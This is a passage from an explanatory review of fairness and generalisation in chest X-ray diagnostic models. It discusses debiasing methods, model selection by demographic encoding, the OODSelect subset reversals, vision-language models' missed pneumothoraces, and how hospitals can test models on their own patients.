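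Methods such as GroupDRO and DANN produced the models that nearly eliminated the 20-point age gap for cardiomegaly in Boston. ReSample reduced gaps only in some settings. DANN and CDANN also produced fair models with little loss of AUROC when Yang and colleagues trained on 14 labels at once.

Other researchers have had less success. Zong and colleagues found no method significantly better than ERM. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) compared several methods on Stanford X-rays, using the same four labels as the 2024 study and eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The table gives averages over the four labels.

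| Method | Equalised-odds gap, in points | AUROC | Age group predicted correctly from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.4 | 0.838 | 72.3% |
| ReSample | 14.3 | 0.831 | 72.2% |
| GroupDRO | 12.4 | 0.821 | 72.0% |
| DANN | 15.7 | 0.818 | 70.9% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 10.9 | 0.834 | 69.4% |

DANN made the gap slightly larger and lowered AUROC by 0.02. But it removed very little demographic information, so this is mainly evidence that DANN can fail to remove that information. Yang and colleagues tried 12 random settings for each method, so their best results show what DANN can achieve after a search.

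### Choosing a model without outside data

Yang and colleagues then tested which Boston measurement best identifies a model that will be fair elsewhere. They kept only models whose AUROC was within 5% of the best ERM model's, then picked one by each of eight criteria, such as the smallest Boston fairness gap or the least accurate prediction of the patient's group from the model's features.

They compared each choice with an "oracle", which sees the outside data and picks the model with the smallest gap there. The score for a criterion is

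gap of the chosen model − gap of the oracle's model

If a criterion picked a model with an 8-point gap on an outside dataset, and the fairest available model had a 3-point gap, the criterion would score 5. The researchers averaged this score over 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. This experiment kept the outside datasets separate, unlike the correlations between Boston and outside gaps.

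The two criteria based on least encoding did better on average than choosing the smallest Boston gap. In a second comparison, the researchers took the model with the smallest Boston gap from each training method, and the models trained with DANN had the smallest excess gap on average.

The 42 combinations are less varied than they may appear. Stanford contributes 16, from four attributes and four labels. NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR record only age and sex, so they contribute eight each, and SIIM adds two for pneumothorax. All the results involving race therefore come from Stanford.

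The average also gives each combination equal weight, however few patients it contains. VinDr-CXR has about 320 films of patients over 80 and 1,020 of patients aged 18 to 40. If pneumothorax were as common in these groups as in the whole collection (0.7%), there would be about two cases in the older group and seven in the younger. With two cases, the FNR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Pneumothorax by age in VinDr-CXR therefore adds mostly noise to the average, yet it has as much weight as effusion by age at Stanford.

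### What the p-values measure

The paper gives p-values for these comparisons in its text but shows the differences in percentage points only in a box plot. The p-values are 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for choosing the model with the least accurate group prediction over the one with the smallest gap, and 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN over ERM.

P-values that small cannot come from 42 results per method. The researchers used a rank-sum test, which compares two lists by how often a value from one is below a value from the other. The smallest possible p-value, which would occur if all 42 of DANN's values were below all 42 of ERM's, is about 6 × 10⁻²⁵.

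The test must have used the bootstrap draws instead. A bootstrap resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the average each time, to show how much the average could vary by chance. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 draws. If θ is the probability that a random DANN draw has a smaller excess gap than a random ERM draw, and there are B draws for each method, the test statistic is approximately

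z = (θ − ½) · √(6B)

For any θ above ½, z grows with the number of draws, B. At the θ implied by the published DANN result, 100 draws would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, and 10,000 draws would give one below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰. A computer can make more draws in seconds without any new patients, hospitals or models, so these p-values do not measure the strength of the evidence.

Working backwards from the published p-values gives a more useful number.

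| Comparison | Published p-value | Implied θ |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate group prediction, against smallest Boston gap | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 76% |
| Lowest AUROC for group prediction, against smallest Boston gap | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 59% |
| DANN, against ERM | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 80% |

If the two averages vary independently and follow normal distributions, a θ of 80% means they differ by only 0.83 standard errors. The corresponding one-sided p-value is about 0.2, which most researchers would not call significant. The evidence could be stronger than this, because both methods are tested on the same outside patients, so some of the chance variation cancels out when they are compared within each draw. Yang and colleagues could check this by reporting the interval for that paired difference.

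The two measures of encoding also differ considerably, although both use the same kind of probe and one would expect them to pick similar models. Choosing by AUROC barely beat choosing by the Boston gap. The evidence for choosing the model with the least encoding is therefore suggestive, but much weaker than the p-values imply.

### Encoding and use

A model can contain information about race without using it to diagnose disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this objection to probes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the published version of their 2021 study. They give the example of coloured shapes described by two features. The same two features may be enough to identify both colour and shape, but in different combinations, so that knowing the colour doesn't help predict the shape. A probe for shape would then work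 perfectly on a model that only classifies colour. They conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information.

The algebra is short. Let h be a film's features and w the weights of the last layer, so that the disease score is w·h. Among patients with the same diagnosis, let δ be the difference between two groups' average features. Their average scores then differ by

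w·δ

A probe learns its own weights, so it can detect δ, the difference between the groups' average features, in any direction. The difference in average disease score depends only on the part of δ that lies along w, the disease classifier's weights. If δ is perpendicular to w, the groups have the same average score, however strongly the features encode the group. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction.

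The same algebra suggests why encoding might still help in choosing a model. Since |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖, a model whose features barely differ between groups cannot have very different average scores for them. A model with large feature differences may look fair only because they cancel. Suppose model A adds two features with equal weight. In Boston, old patients average 1 higher on the first feature and 1 lower on the second, so the groups' average scores are equal. At the next hospital the second difference shrinks to 0.4, and the average scores now differ by 0.6. Model B's features differ by only 0.2 in total in Boston. If the new hospital changes that difference by the same 60%, it becomes at most 0.32. Choosing by the Boston gap would therefore favour A, even though B, the model favoured by encoding, has the smaller gap at the new hospital.

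The argument holds only if the features stay uninformative at the new hospital, and they may not. If that hospital uses portable machines mainly for its oldest patients, features that don't predict age in Boston could predict it there.

To test whether models use the demographic information they encode, researchers can vary how strongly it is encoded and check whether the fairness gap changes too. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes such a test, based on the correlation between encoding and fairness across models. By that standard, the correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the 2024 study suggest that models use this information. Glocker and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, although they designed it for another purpose. They trained a second version of their network to predict race and sex as well as disease from the same features. The table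 shows how much higher the error rate was for Black patients than for White patients, in percentage points.

| Test data and error | Disease only | Disease, race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, effusion, FNR | 5 | 12 |
| Stanford, effusion, FNR | 6 | 8 |
| Boston, No Finding, FPR | 6 | 9 |
| Stanford, No Finding, FPR | 3 | 2 |

Three of the four gaps grew, and the gap for effusion in Boston more than doubled. AUROC for Black and White patients changed by no more than 0.01. The results for sex were less consistent. The gap for "No Finding" rose from 0 to 5 points at Stanford and fell from 2 to 0 in Boston. The comparison used one pair of networks per hospital, so it is weak evidence that encoding can widen gaps, though it is good evidence that encoding does not always do so.

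*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* found no such link. It tested several adapters, which are small networks placed on top of a frozen foundation model, in this case Rad-DINO. One kind of adapter combines information from four of Rad-DINO's layers. A probe recognised race less accurately when this adapter used early layers (AUROC 0.86 to 0.88) than when it used late layers (about 0.95), yet the early layers gave the largest differences in performance between groups.

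This result conflicts less with the 2024 study than it appears to, because it concerns gaps in AUROC, not error rates. A model that lowered every Black patient's effusion score by the same amount would miss more effusions in Black patients, but its AUROC among those patients would not change.

Gaps of this kind may be common. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest radiograph models and found no statistically significant racial difference in AUROC for any model at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. They attribute differences in error rates to the threshold that all groups share, and suggest that developers examine it for each group before retraining a model. Setting a separate threshold for each group can close a gap at the first hospital without changing the model, but developers have no labelled patients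 from an unseen hospital to set thresholds for it.

### Clinical relevance, calibration and levelling down

Removing demographic information may also remove something doctors want a model to use. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex, which directly affects breast cancer risk. They suggest that a model's reliance on such a factor should match the factor's causal effect. Race is harder to handle because it may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and that effect can vary between places. They leave the decision to those who deploy the model. The patient's age is less useful to a model when the finding, such as a large effusion, is visible on the film.

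Fairer models in Boston also tended to be less evenly calibrated across groups. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% probability of a finding have that finding. The expected calibration error is the average size of the difference between predicted probabilities and actual rates, and the calibration gap is the difference in that error between two groups. For "No Finding", the correlation between the fairness gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together.

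Different disease rates produce this conflict. Suppose 50% of young patients and 20% of old patients are healthy, and a certain lung appearance is four times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones. A calibrated model gives a young patient with this appearance an 80% probability of being healthy, and an old patient 50%. At a threshold of 60%, it classifies only the young patient as healthy, so it misses more illness in young patients. A model that gave both patients 65% would treat them alike, but its probability would be too low for the young patient and too high for the old one. While the rates differ, only a perfect classifier could avoid this conflict.

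Losing calibration in Boston matters less to a hospital buying the model elsewhere, because good calibration often would not carry over to its patients. Effusion affects 8.1% of patients under 40 in Boston and 27.0% at Stanford. If an image feature is four times as common in patients with an effusion as in those without one, a patient under 40 with that feature has a 26% probability of effusion in Boston and 60% at Stanford. A model that learned Boston's rate would greatly underestimate the probability for this age group at Stanford, and the hospital would need to recalibrate it whether or not it was fair.

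Fairer models had worse calibration, and for "No Finding" and effusion they also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, a summary of how often positive results are correct across thresholds.

A model can also narrow the gap by performing worse for one or both groups, which researchers call levelling down. If a model misses 20% of ill patients in one group and 30% in the other, a new version that misses 30% in both closes the gap only by missing more patients in the first group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their limit on the loss of AUROC excludes the worst cases, but AUROC does not measure the error rates at the threshold in use. The score in the selection experiment is based only on the gap, so it would rank a model that misses 30% in both groups above one that misses 10% in one group and 15% in the other. A developer who follows the encoding rule should therefore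 check each group's FNR and FPR as well as the difference between groups.

### Synthetic training images

Another option is to change the training data. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to create images by gradually removing noise, on 201,055 Stanford films. They used it to generate films with particular diagnoses, trained classifiers for five findings on the generated films, and tested the classifiers on 17,723 NIH films. They used no NIH data to build the diffusion model or the classifiers, so this was a test at an outside hospital.

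Compared with the baseline, average AUROC on the NIH films rose by 5.2%, and the difference in AUROC between men and women fell by 44.6%. Both figures are relative changes, so a 44.6% fall would reduce a gap of 0.02 to 0.011. The racial gap fell by 31.7%, but the researchers could measure it only on Stanford films. These results do not show that the classifier missed illness at more equal rates across groups, because a gap in AUROC can shrink while a gap in FNR grows.

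The reason for the improvement is also unclear. The best chest classifier was trained only on synthetic films. The researchers specified the diagnosis when they generated these films, but not the patient's sex, so they did not deliberately add films of women. They describe diffusion models as a form of regularisation, a way to stop a classifier from fitting quirks of its training data. That could help both sexes at a new hospital, especially the one the classifier serves worse.

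The gains were larger for skin images. The researchers made one sex rare in the US training data, with at most 100 cases, and generated extra images for each combination of sex and diagnosis. On Australian cases, sensitivity for three skin cancers rose by 63.5% relative to the baseline, and the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. But here the researchers had also trained the diffusion model on unlabelled images from Australia, so a developer with data from only one site could not repeat the method exactly.

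Synthetic images can also copy the faults of the original data. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may produce only one typical form of a disease for a small group, or depict the disease incorrectly, and that a classifier trained on those images may then make confident mistakes. They recommend testing on real data, ideally from another source.

### Separating demographic from disease features

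Recent methods try to separate a model's disease features from its demographic features and use only the disease features for diagnosis. Sun and colleagues' method does this by penalising correlations between the two sets, and it had the smallest fairness gap in their Stanford comparison.

*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) combines an adversary like DANN's with a mask that selects the image patches most relevant to the label. Its fairness measure for "No Finding" is the lowest group's true-positive rate divided by the highest group's, so 1 means the rates are equal.

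| Groups compared | Data | Ordinary network | Stride-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Boston | 0.680 | 0.870 |
| Race | Stanford | 0.480 | 0.803 |
| Race and sex | Boston | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| Race and sex | Stanford | 0.460 | 0.466 |

The improvement was large for race but almost disappeared for groups defined by both race and sex. On a second measure, the ratio of the lowest group accuracy to the highest, Stride-Net was less fair than the ordinary network for these groups in Boston (0.879 against 0.918).

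An artificial shift can show whether separation helps when demographic links change. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) selected Stanford training films so that effusion was closely tied to sex and age, then reversed both links in a test set. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 42.6%, while that of the paper's method fell from 86.3% to 70.4%. Rebalancing the training films did about as well on the reversed test, with 70.3%. The benefit in practice would probably be smaller, because such links seldom reverse completely between real hospitals. For example, old patients have more effusions than young ones in both Boston and Stanford.

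In *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) edited the X-rays themselves to hide sex and age. At a moderate setting, diagnostic AUROC stayed within five points of its original level, but another network could still recognise sex with an AUROC of about 0.80. This fits Gichoya and colleagues' warning that demographic information is hard to isolate in an X-ray.

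Few of these methods have faced the question that matters to an outside buyer.

| Work | Approach | Training source | Fairness at an outside hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | DANN; choice by least encoding | Boston | Tested on five datasets |
| Ktena and colleagues | Synthetic chest films | Stanford | Tested on NIH, for sex only |
| Sun and colleagues | Separated features | Stanford | Not tested |
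| Rashid and colleagues | Separated features | Boston and Stanford | Not tested |
| Fay and colleagues | Separated features | Stanford, for chest films | Artificial shift only |
| Solomon and colleagues | Edited films | NIH | Not tested |
| *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* | Adapters on a foundation model | Boston | Not tested |

Some of the missing tests would take little work. Rashid and colleagues already have models trained on Boston films and on Stanford films, with race and sex recorded for both, so they could test each model on the other hospital's films without training a new one.

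## 2025: patients for whom the accuracy relation reverses

A strong overall correlation between in-distribution and external accuracy can hide subsets of the external data on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues found that, for chest radiographs, such a subset can contain more than three-quarters of the images.

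The researchers trained 1,800 models to separate "No Finding" films from films with a finding. They used training films from four collections (CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR) and outside films from MIMIC-CXR in Boston. The models covered more than 35 architectures, from the early network AlexNet to recent vision transformers, and were much more varied than the DenseNet-121 models of the 2024 study. The researchers measured the percentage of films classified correctly rather than AUROC.

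Across all 71,433 Boston films, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a chosen subset of 55,000 films, it was −0.60.

### How OODSelect finds the subset

The search method, OODSelect, starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each outside image. An entry is 1 if the model classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented table with three models and six images.

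| Model | ID accuracy | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Q | 80% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| R | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |

Across all six images, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. On images 1 and 2 alone, it falls from 100% to 50% to 0% as ID accuracy rises, so choosing these two gives the lowest possible correlation for a pair of images.

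Nobody can try every subset of 71,433 images. Salaudeen and colleagues instead gave each image a weight sᵢ between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights by gradient descent, in many small steps, to minimise

r(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(Σsᵢ − S)²

Here r is the Pearson correlation across models, after the probit rescaling, and S is the target subset size. The second term penalises weights that don't sum to S, and λ controls how heavily. The search restarts from several random points, but subsets with even lower correlations may still exist.

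Anyone who searches this hard will find some reversal by chance. To guard against that, the researchers ran the search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose among the results, and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%, about 360 models.

### Results and controls

The paper's appendix compares OODSelect's choices with random subsets of the same size, and with the images that the models most often misclassified.

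| Boston films chosen | Share of all films | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | −0.69 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | 10% | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 65,000 | 91% | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

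The appendix gives a correlation of −0.46 for 55,000 films, weaker than the −0.60 in the main results. The correlation changes quickly around this size, so the value for 50,000 films is safer to remember. It is strongly negative, and so is the rank correlation (−0.87), which means a few unusual models did not produce the result.

Random subsets kept the strong positive relation. The most misclassified films served as a control to test whether OODSelect had merely selected difficult cases. For large subsets, the control shows that it had not. For small subsets, the control is of little use. Its correlation is exactly 0.00 at every size up to 1,000, probably because every model misclassified all of those films, leaving no variation to correlate. Between 2,500 and 15,000 films, the control's correlation is also negative, so difficulty may account for a small part of the reversal.

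Salaudeen and colleagues also tried picking the outside images that looked least like the training images, as measured by CLIP, a general model of images and text. Across their datasets, these selections often gave positive correlations and never produced the strong reversals seen with OODSelect, so an unusual appearance is evidently not enough to cause a strong reversal.

### How most films can trend downwards

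If 77% of the films trend downwards, the other 23% have to make up for it. Let b₁ be the change in accuracy on the subset for each extra point of ID accuracy, and b₂ the change on the remaining films. On the ordinary percentage scale,

overall change = 0.77b₁ + 0.23b₂

If b₁ is negative, the total is positive only if b₂ is more than 3.3 times (0.77/0.23) the magnitude of b₁. Suppose a model with 70% ID accuracy is right for 64% of the subset and 50% of the remaining films, and a model with 80% ID accuracy is right for 62% and 70%. The second model is 2 points less accurate on the subset, which makes up 77% of the films, but 20 points more accurate on the rest, so its overall accuracy in Boston is 63.8%, compared with 60.8% for the first.

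A correlation doesn't measure how far accuracy falls, and even a correlation of −1 is compatible with a tiny loss. The size of the subset can also mislead. Suppose that on 5,000 films, accuracy falls from 70% to 60% as the models improve. If we add 45,000 easy films that every model gets right, accuracy on the combined 50,000 falls from 97% to 96%. The subset is now ten times as large, but the correlation on the percentage scale is unchanged because the added films raise every model's number of correct answers equally. OODSelect has to select as many films as the researchers specify, so it can fill the subset with films on which the models hardly differ. The correlations don't show how many of the 50,000 films are of this kind.

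For a hospital that will use one model for everyone, the overall relation is still the right guide to the total number of errors, but the reversal could matter for fairness. Suppose, for the two invented models above, that 85% of group A's films are in the subset but only 60% of group B's. Switching to the better model raises accuracy by 1.3 points in group A and 6.8 in group B. A hospital that chose the better model on accuracy alone would unintentionally change its fairness gap by 5.5 points.

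### Who is in the subset

Salaudeen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the subset and the full Boston collection in the mix of sexes and races, in combinations of sex and ethnicity, and in how many films had the labels "Pleural Other" (a pleural abnormality without its own label) and "Support Devices" (tubes, lines and pacemakers). *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from the researchers' own department, MIT EECS, reports that models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest).

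With this many films, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The subset also contains most of the films, so it must resemble the full set. Comparing it with the films left out would show the contrast better. If women account for 48% of all films and 50% of the subset, they account for only 41% of the films left out.

These findings don't give doctors a way to recognise such patients beforehand. OODSelect needs the correct label for every external radiograph and predictions from about a thousand models. Knowing that the subset has somewhat more or fewer women than average doesn't tell anyone whether a particular woman is in it. The researchers also had language models describe what the selected images had in common. For ordinary photographs, the descriptions included "frost" and "motion blur" but were inconsistent. The researchers doubt that such descriptions would work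 for radiographs, because networks can use features that people cannot see.

A different method suggests that doctors could recognise some of the patients a model serves badly. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a cardiomegaly model on Stanford X-rays and used an algorithm to group 22,281 test X-rays by their image features and the model's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 resulting groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded details such as sex, race or diagnosis.

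Many of the groups had an obvious common feature, most often a support device or the view (frontal or side, front-to-back or back-to-front), which a radiographer knows before the model runs. Other groups had no such feature. Two groups with support devices and otherwise similar records differed by 24 percentage points in the share of cardiomegaly cases the model caught, and the more than 80 recorded factors did not explain the difference.

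The worst group's results are less surprising than they seem, because it consisted of films that the model scored as positive. The model therefore caught nearly all the ill patients in it (98%) and cleared almost none of the healthy ones (2%). Bissoto and colleagues also studied only one model at its training hospital, so their groups show where that model fails but not where the ranking of models reverses. Still, support devices were prominent in both studies, so they are a sensible place to look first.

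### What the held-out models rule out

Better models of this kind tend to do worse on the films in the subset. The pattern also held in the 360 held-out models, which rules out the simplest objection, that the subset reflects only chance quirks of the models used to find it.

But a random split puts closely related models on both sides, such as a ResNet-50 in the search set and a ResNet-152 in the test set. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with different model families on each side, for example searching with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. The reversal weakened but did not disappear. A buyer comparing products built on different architectures should expect the weaker reversal.

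All the models, whatever their family, learned from the same four collections. The researchers held out models but not patients, so the final correlations use the same films that the search selected, with the same labels. Nobody can yet say whether next year's patients in Boston would include a similar subset, because there is no rule for assigning a new patient to it.

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, did not show the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues tested several without training them on the task, and their ID and OOD accuracy on the selected chest films had a correlation of 0.94. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. The models were not known to have been trained on either set, so both may have been new to them. Since the collections are public, the models' training data may instead have included both. In either case, the labels "ID"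 and "OOD" would not apply. The result does show that the reversal depends on what models learned from the four training collections and is not a fixed property of these patients.

### Whether spurious correlations are the cause

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the models' reliance on spurious correlations, which raises in-distribution accuracy but causes errors on some Boston films.

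*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible example from a small study, which trained two networks on Stanford films and tested them there and in Boston. For pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 had the higher AUROC at Stanford (0.935 against 0.914), but ResNet-50 had the higher AUROC in Boston (0.836 against 0.810). Heat maps suggested that DenseNet-121 had learned to rely on the upper right lung. They were concentrated there in 15 of the 18 films where it confidently and correctly reported a pneumothorax, and in all eight films where it was confidently wrong. The researchers suspect that pneumothoraces caused by inserting catheters on the right side are common at Stanford. The change in ranking is itself weak evidence, because the Stanford test had only 202 films and the confidence intervals overlap at both hospitals.

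Wrong labels could also produce a reversal, even if the models used no shortcut. Two models that read 70% and 80% of films correctly would score 30% and 20% on the mislabelled ones, so the better model would appear worse. In the checks described earlier, radiologists rejected 15% to 36% of Boston's "No Finding" labels, which would amount to 6% to 14% of all its films. Such errors could explain the negative correlation among the most misclassified films.

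Differences in labelling rules would have a similar effect. In Boston, a film that shows a pacemaker but no disease may count as "No Finding". If another collection counts that film as abnormal, the models that best learned that collection's rule will disagree with Boston's label most often. This might be why support devices stand out in the subset, though it is a guess.

Different decision thresholds could also explain the reversal. Suppose model A flags 80% of films with a finding and clears 70% of those without, while model B flags 90% and clears 65%. About 60% of Boston films have a finding, so B is more accurate overall (80% against 76%). But B is less accurate on the films without a finding, which make up 40% of the collection. A search for a reversal would pick out those films even if the models differ only in their thresholds, with B's set to flag more films. Easy films could then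 enlarge the subset well beyond 40%.

Two checks would help distinguish between these explanations. Radiologists could reread a sample of the selected films, and the researchers could repeat the search separately among films with and without a finding. If the reversal persisted in both checks, shortcuts would be a much more convincing explanation.

Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the view that a cue should not be called spurious if it still improves average accuracy at the new hospital. They reply that such a cue harms the patients for whom it is wrong, and that an average hides this harm. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling, but they softened this to "can be" in the conference abstract. The experiments better support the softer wording, because a search for reversals cannot show how often pooling produces the correlation.

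### The claim about the worst model

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the paper's senior researcher, told MIT EECS that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages correspond to the sizes of the subsets OODSelect found in different datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using the largest subset whose correlation is −0.3 or lower. Applying that rule to their appendix gives the following results.

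| Outside data | Largest subset, share of images | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest films, Boston | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
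| Sketches | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

These are trends across many models, and they don't show that the best model came last. If the two accuracies are jointly normal, the probability that the better of two random models on ID data does worse on the subset is

½ − arcsin(r)/π

With an r of −0.46, the better of two models on ID data would do worse on the subset 65% of the time. At 50,000 films, where r is −0.83, this rises to 81%. For the sketches and one of the tissue hospitals, the rank correlation is positive, so the better models on ID data tended to rank higher on the subset too. A few extreme models probably explain the negative Pearson correlation in those cases.

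The article also says the chest result applies to up to 75% of patients at a second hospital. However, the experiment counted films, and one patient may have many. Its models were also trained on four collections, so it did not test a move from one hospital to another. A fairer summary is that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to be less accurate on most of the Boston films, though the correlations do not show how much less.

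### Diagnoses that an average hides

Any hospital can define subsets by diagnosis in advance, without the search that OODSelect requires. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five openly available models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on NIH films. Each sex and age band had equal numbers of films, and half of the films for each finding were positive. One model answered "no" almost every time. The table shows the percentage of the 432 positive films for each finding that each of the other four models detected.

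| Finding | MedGemma | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Cardiomegaly | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Effusion | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Mass | 46.1% | 61.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Nodule | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |

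MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8% against Lingshu's 62.0%, but it missed 62% of the pneumothoraces, while Lingshu missed 33%. MedGemma also reported atelectasis in about 68% of the films without it. A hospital that wanted help with pneumothorax and chose between the two models by overall accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

The average did not really hide the zeros, though they are more striking. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL scored 53.4% and 51.8% overall, where guessing gives 50%, so few buyers would have considered either. The greater danger is how these models express their mistakes. They typically wrote that the lungs were fully inflated, in fluent, specific language with no sign of doubt. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 97.6% confidence on pneumothorax questions but answered only half of them correctly.

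Kale and Bajwa tried to fix the failure by changing the prompts, image resolution and model size. Qwen2.5-VL detected no pneumothorax with any of four prompts, and none in 100 films at full resolution. A version ten times larger found 19 of 432. When HuatuoGPT-Vision had to answer in one word, it detected 79% of nodules but only 6% of pneumothoraces, and its false alarms for nodules rose by about as much as its detections.

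The paper then repeated the test on SIIM's films, on which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Both models again found none of the 432 pneumothoraces, even among the largest. The radiologists' outlines rule out bad labels as the cause. The paper calls this dataset independent, but its films also come from the NIH, so the test doesn't show what happens at another hospital. Lingshu again did better than MedGemma, this time on a measure that accounts for false alarms. The average of the share of ill patients caught and the share of healthy patients cleared was 80.6% for Lingshu and 71.1% for MedGemma.

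A probe, like those used to find race in a model's features, could detect pneumothorax from the internal features of the two failing models. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represent the condition weakly and also suppress it when they answer. If so, part of the failure comes from how the models turn these features into a "yes" or "no", and a developer might be able to correct that part without retraining the whole network.

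## Testing a model on a hospital's own patients

A small fairness gap at the training hospital may not hold elsewhere, so the 2024 study's researchers advise hospitals to measure the gap themselves. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, told Trafton that hospitals should thoroughly evaluate outside models on their own data, and train their own models whenever they have enough data.

Few hospitals have enough images to train their own model. The Boston models were trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays, and a hospital that takes 40,000 a year would need more than six years to collect that many. A hospital that does train its own model still has to test it, but at least the test patients will resemble the patients it will be used on.

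### What a local test needs

The hospital first needs reliable labels for its own images. Software that extracts labels from radiology reports makes too many mistakes for this purpose, so a radiologist should check the labels.

The hospital also has to choose the operating threshold before it looks at the results. If it uses the same images to choose the threshold and to measure the errors, the results will look better than they should. It can avoid this by keeping the developer's threshold or by setting its own on a separate set of images.

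The results should include each group's FNR and FPR, with confidence intervals, and the gaps between groups. The hospital has to repeat the test because machines, patients and software versions change. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring overall performance, performance in each group, and clinical outcomes.

*The Challenge Dataset*, by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, describes a small local test from 2022. Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Ontario, was considering an outside developer's model that flags abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists read them sooner. The researchers ran the model on the 250 most recent X-rays taken from back to front, using labels verified by a radiologist.

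The developer had reported that the model caught 95.9% of abnormal films. At Trillium it caught 75.2% (95% interval 66.8% to 82.4%), so its false negative rate was about six times the reported rate. The share of normal films it correctly cleared fell from 93.4% to 82.9%. A radiologist who reviewed individual errors found that the model had missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency. Three models the researchers had trained on public data also missed it.

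The test did not compare ethnic groups, because Trillium does not routinely record ethnicity. It was also too small to measure most fairness gaps. If half of the 250 films were abnormal, and half of those were of women, the confidence interval for the gap in false negative rate between women and men would be about plus or minus 15 percentage points.

### How many patients a fairness test needs

Suppose the two groups have the same number of ill patients, n, and the model misses a share p of them in each. From the standard error of a gap, a 95% interval of plus or minus w requires

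n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96/w)²

If p is 30% and w is 5 points, n is 0.42 × 1,537, or about 650 ill patients in each group. In Boston, 3.4% of films show a pneumothorax, so the hospital would need about 19,000 patients per group to find that many. The table gives the numbers for other intervals and for effusion, which is more common.

| Interval around the gap | Ill patients per group | All patients per group, effusion (20.0%) | All patients per group, pneumothorax (3.4%) |
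|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 160 | 800 | 4,700 |
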